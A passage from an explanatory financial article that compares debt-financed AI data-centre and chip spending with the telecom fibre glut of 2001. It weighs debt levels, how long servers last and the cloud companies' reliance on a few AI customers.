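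On debt, the four companies still look much safer than the telecom builders, because their existing businesses bring in enough cash to repay what they owe. But the industry as a whole is becoming more like the telecom builders. Borrowing for advanced computing passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, and now makes up about 31% of new bonds from highly rated companies outside finance, according to 第一财经. If demand fell, specialist cloud companies and data centre developers would probably fail first, because they have no income from search engines or office software to support them.

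A glut of AI servers would be less useful to the public than the glut of telecom cables was, because servers have short lives. Buyers of bankrupt telecom networks got cables that worked for decades, but buyers of unused AI servers would have only a few years to find a use for them. About a third of the money goes on buildings and power equipment, which would last. A glut of chips might also end sooner than a glut of fibre, because owners could stop replacing old machines, but it would still take several years because most of the chips are new.

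OpenAI and Anthropic account for over a third of the three cloud companies' signed contracts, and no telecom builder had customers as important to the whole industry. The four companies have hundreds of millions of other customers, but few of them have promised to pay for AI computing years in advance. Having many customers did not protect telecom companies in 2001, because many of those customers were internet start-ups that depended on the same optimistic investors and ran out of money at about the same time.
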